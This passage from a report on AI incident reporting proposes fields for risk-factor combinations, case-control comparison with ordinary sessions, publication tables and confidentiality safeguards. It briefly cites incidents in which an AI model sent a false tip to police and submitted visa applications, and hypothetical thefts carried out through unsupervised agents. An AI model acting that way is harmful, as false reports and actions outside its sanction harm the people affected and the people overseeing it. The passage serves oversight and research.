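| Opaque intermediary between the user and the model provider | Unknown |
| Agent acting without step-by-step approval | Yes |
| All factors marked "yes" present when the harmful action occurred | Yes |
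| Evidence for each answer | Session log for the data and the approval setting; no record of the prompt's route |
| Could a person still have stopped the action? | No |
| Who is reporting, and under which rule | Deployer, voluntary |

The two dates matter because companies can take months to notice an incident. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it in late September. Researchers who compare incidents with ordinary use should compare July incidents with July sessions, even if the reports arrived later.

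Incident reports should record how many sessions each incident covered, so that analysts can keep the unit of analysis consistent. Anthropic's model submitted one of its visa applications in May and the other 19 in August. An editor might reasonably record this as one incident, even though the model may have submitted the applications in 20 separate sessions. Suppose one of the 30 incidents with all three factors in the earlier example covered 20 sessions and every other incident covered one. The combination would account for 30% of incidents but 41% of the sessions involved. Either figure is usable as long as the exposure data uses the same unit.

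The last field is needed because legal duties, voluntary schemes and newspaper stories each bring in different kinds of incident. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard contents for mandatory reports, covering the harm, technical data, affected entities and context, and want voluntary and citizen reports to draw on them too. This would make the reports' content easier to combine than it is today, but researchers should still analyse the three kinds of report separately before pooling them.

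Near-miss reports need the same fields as incident reports. Suppose thieves attack 100 supervised sessions and 100 unsupervised ones, and in 80 of the supervised sessions a person refuses the agent's request. A database of only completed thefts would hold 20 from supervised sessions and 100 from unsupervised ones. Without the 80 near misses, an analyst couldn't tell whether supervision had stopped thefts or thieves had avoided supervised sessions. GovAI also recommends mandatory reporting of near misses.

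### Comparing incidents with ordinary use

The same form should go to people running a random sample of ordinary sessions, as in the third view. Epidemiologists call this design a case-control study and use it to compare people who have a disease with people who don't.

Suppose 30 out of 1,000 ordinary sessions have all three factors, compared with 30 out of 100 incidents. The risk ratio is about 14, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 24. Reporting bias could explain the whole ratio only if incidents with all three factors were at least eight times as likely as other incidents to reach the database. Without the ordinary sessions, a reporting advantage of 30% was enough. The second sample can therefore show that only an extreme reporting bias would change the conclusion, though it doesn't remove the bias.

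The ordinary sessions have to come from the population whose incidents would be reported. If only large American developers have to report, sessions from small European businesses are the wrong comparison. A regulator could require companies that file incident reports to also sample ordinary sessions from their own logs, using the same definitions as in the reports.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a table that counts the records for every combination of "yes" and "no", plus the number with an "unknown". Hiding a single small cell doesn't protect anybody if the totals are also published. Suppose an agency sorts 60 hospital incidents as follows.

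| Incidents at hospitals | Agent unsupervised | Agent supervised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 41 | 3 | 44 |
| No sensitive data | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 53 | 7 | 60 |

If the agency hides only the 3, anyone can recover it by subtracting 41 from 44. Hiding all four inner cells prevents this, and the Fréchet bounds still show that between 37 and 44 of the incidents had both factors. So readers lose little information from suppression when the factors are common, as they tend to be in incident data. In data on ordinary use, where the combination may be rare, adding random noise is still better.

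When only marginal prevalences exist, the publisher should give the range first and any model estimate second, together with the assumption behind it. A journalist is likely to quote whichever figure comes first. For the three hypothetical surveys, a statement could read like this:

> Three surveys in October 2026 each checked 1,000 work sessions, chosen at random from the same population, for a different risk factor. They found sensitive data in 40% of sessions, an opaque intermediary in 30%, and an agent working without step-by-step approval in 25%. All three could have occurred together in anywhere from 0% to 25% of sessions, or 0% to 28% after allowing for sampling error. If the factors were independent, the figure would be 3%, but the surveys can't test that assumption. These figures measure how often the conditions for harm were present, not how often harm occurred.

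If an agency also has incident reports, it should present them separately:

The agency received 100 incident reports, each about one session. In 30, the reporter confirmed all three factors. In 52, at least one factor was absent. In the other 18, the reporter marked at least one factor "unknown", so all three may have been present. All three factors were therefore present in 30% to 48% of reported incidents. Some kinds of incident are more likely than others to reach the agency, so these figures don't describe unreported incidents or ordinary use.

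An agency that counted the 18 unclear reports as "no" would have published 30% as though it were exact.

### Cost and confidentiality

Extra fields take little time to fill in when the answers are known. If it took five minutes to add the three factors to a record, editors would need about 133 hours for all 1,597 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of July 2026. But news stories seldom contain the answers, and tracing a prompt through a chain of resellers could take an engineer days, which a firm with 72 hours to report may not have.

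"Unknown" is a reasonable answer at that stage, provided that the firm has to update it. The EU AI Act allows a provider to file an incomplete report and complete it later. Some firms might choose "unknown" every time to save effort or avoid embarrassment. The form could discourage this by distinguishing "not investigated" from "investigated but couldn't tell". If 90 of 100 reports still list "unknown" for intermediaries, regulators will at least learn that firms rarely know where their prompts go.

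Perset and colleagues kept most of their criteria optional to streamline reporting. A long mandatory form could discourage volunteers, and making reports complete isn't worth losing half of them. But three mandatory questions that accept "unknown" as an answer are unlikely to discourage many people. Optional fields can also bias the data. If the people who fill them in mostly have unusual cases to report, the answers will over-represent those cases.

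The ordinary sample takes more work. If checking one session takes ten minutes, 1,000 sessions take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. A large developer or an insurer has the staff for that. A small firm doesn't, but it could check 20 sessions as part of a larger scheme.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A firm that ticks "yes" for all three factors has put in writing that it let an unsupervised agent handle sensitive data through a service it hadn't vetted. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. These fields may therefore make firms less willing to report incidents with all three factors, and the records would then undercount the combination.

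GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report incidents early and candidly from some legal consequences. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026), a news post by the software company Emergent, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies in November to limit such companies' regulatory liability for 12 months. That protection wouldn't stop private lawsuits, so companies might still withhold information.

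*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the anonymity of reporters as one of seven design choices. Full anonymity would encourage candour, but it would prevent officials from following up on a field marked "unknown" or noticing that a developer and its customer had reported the same theft. One compromise is for an independent body to receive the names and factor fields, remove duplicates, and publish only the combined counts. Aviation and medicine have long used reporting systems, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) draws on healthcare and transport in its proposal for AI.

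California law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, beginning in 2027. If the state added the three factors to its incident form, it could include the combined table in that publication. If very few incidents qualify, though, even the combined table might identify a company, and the state might have to pool several years of data before publishing it.
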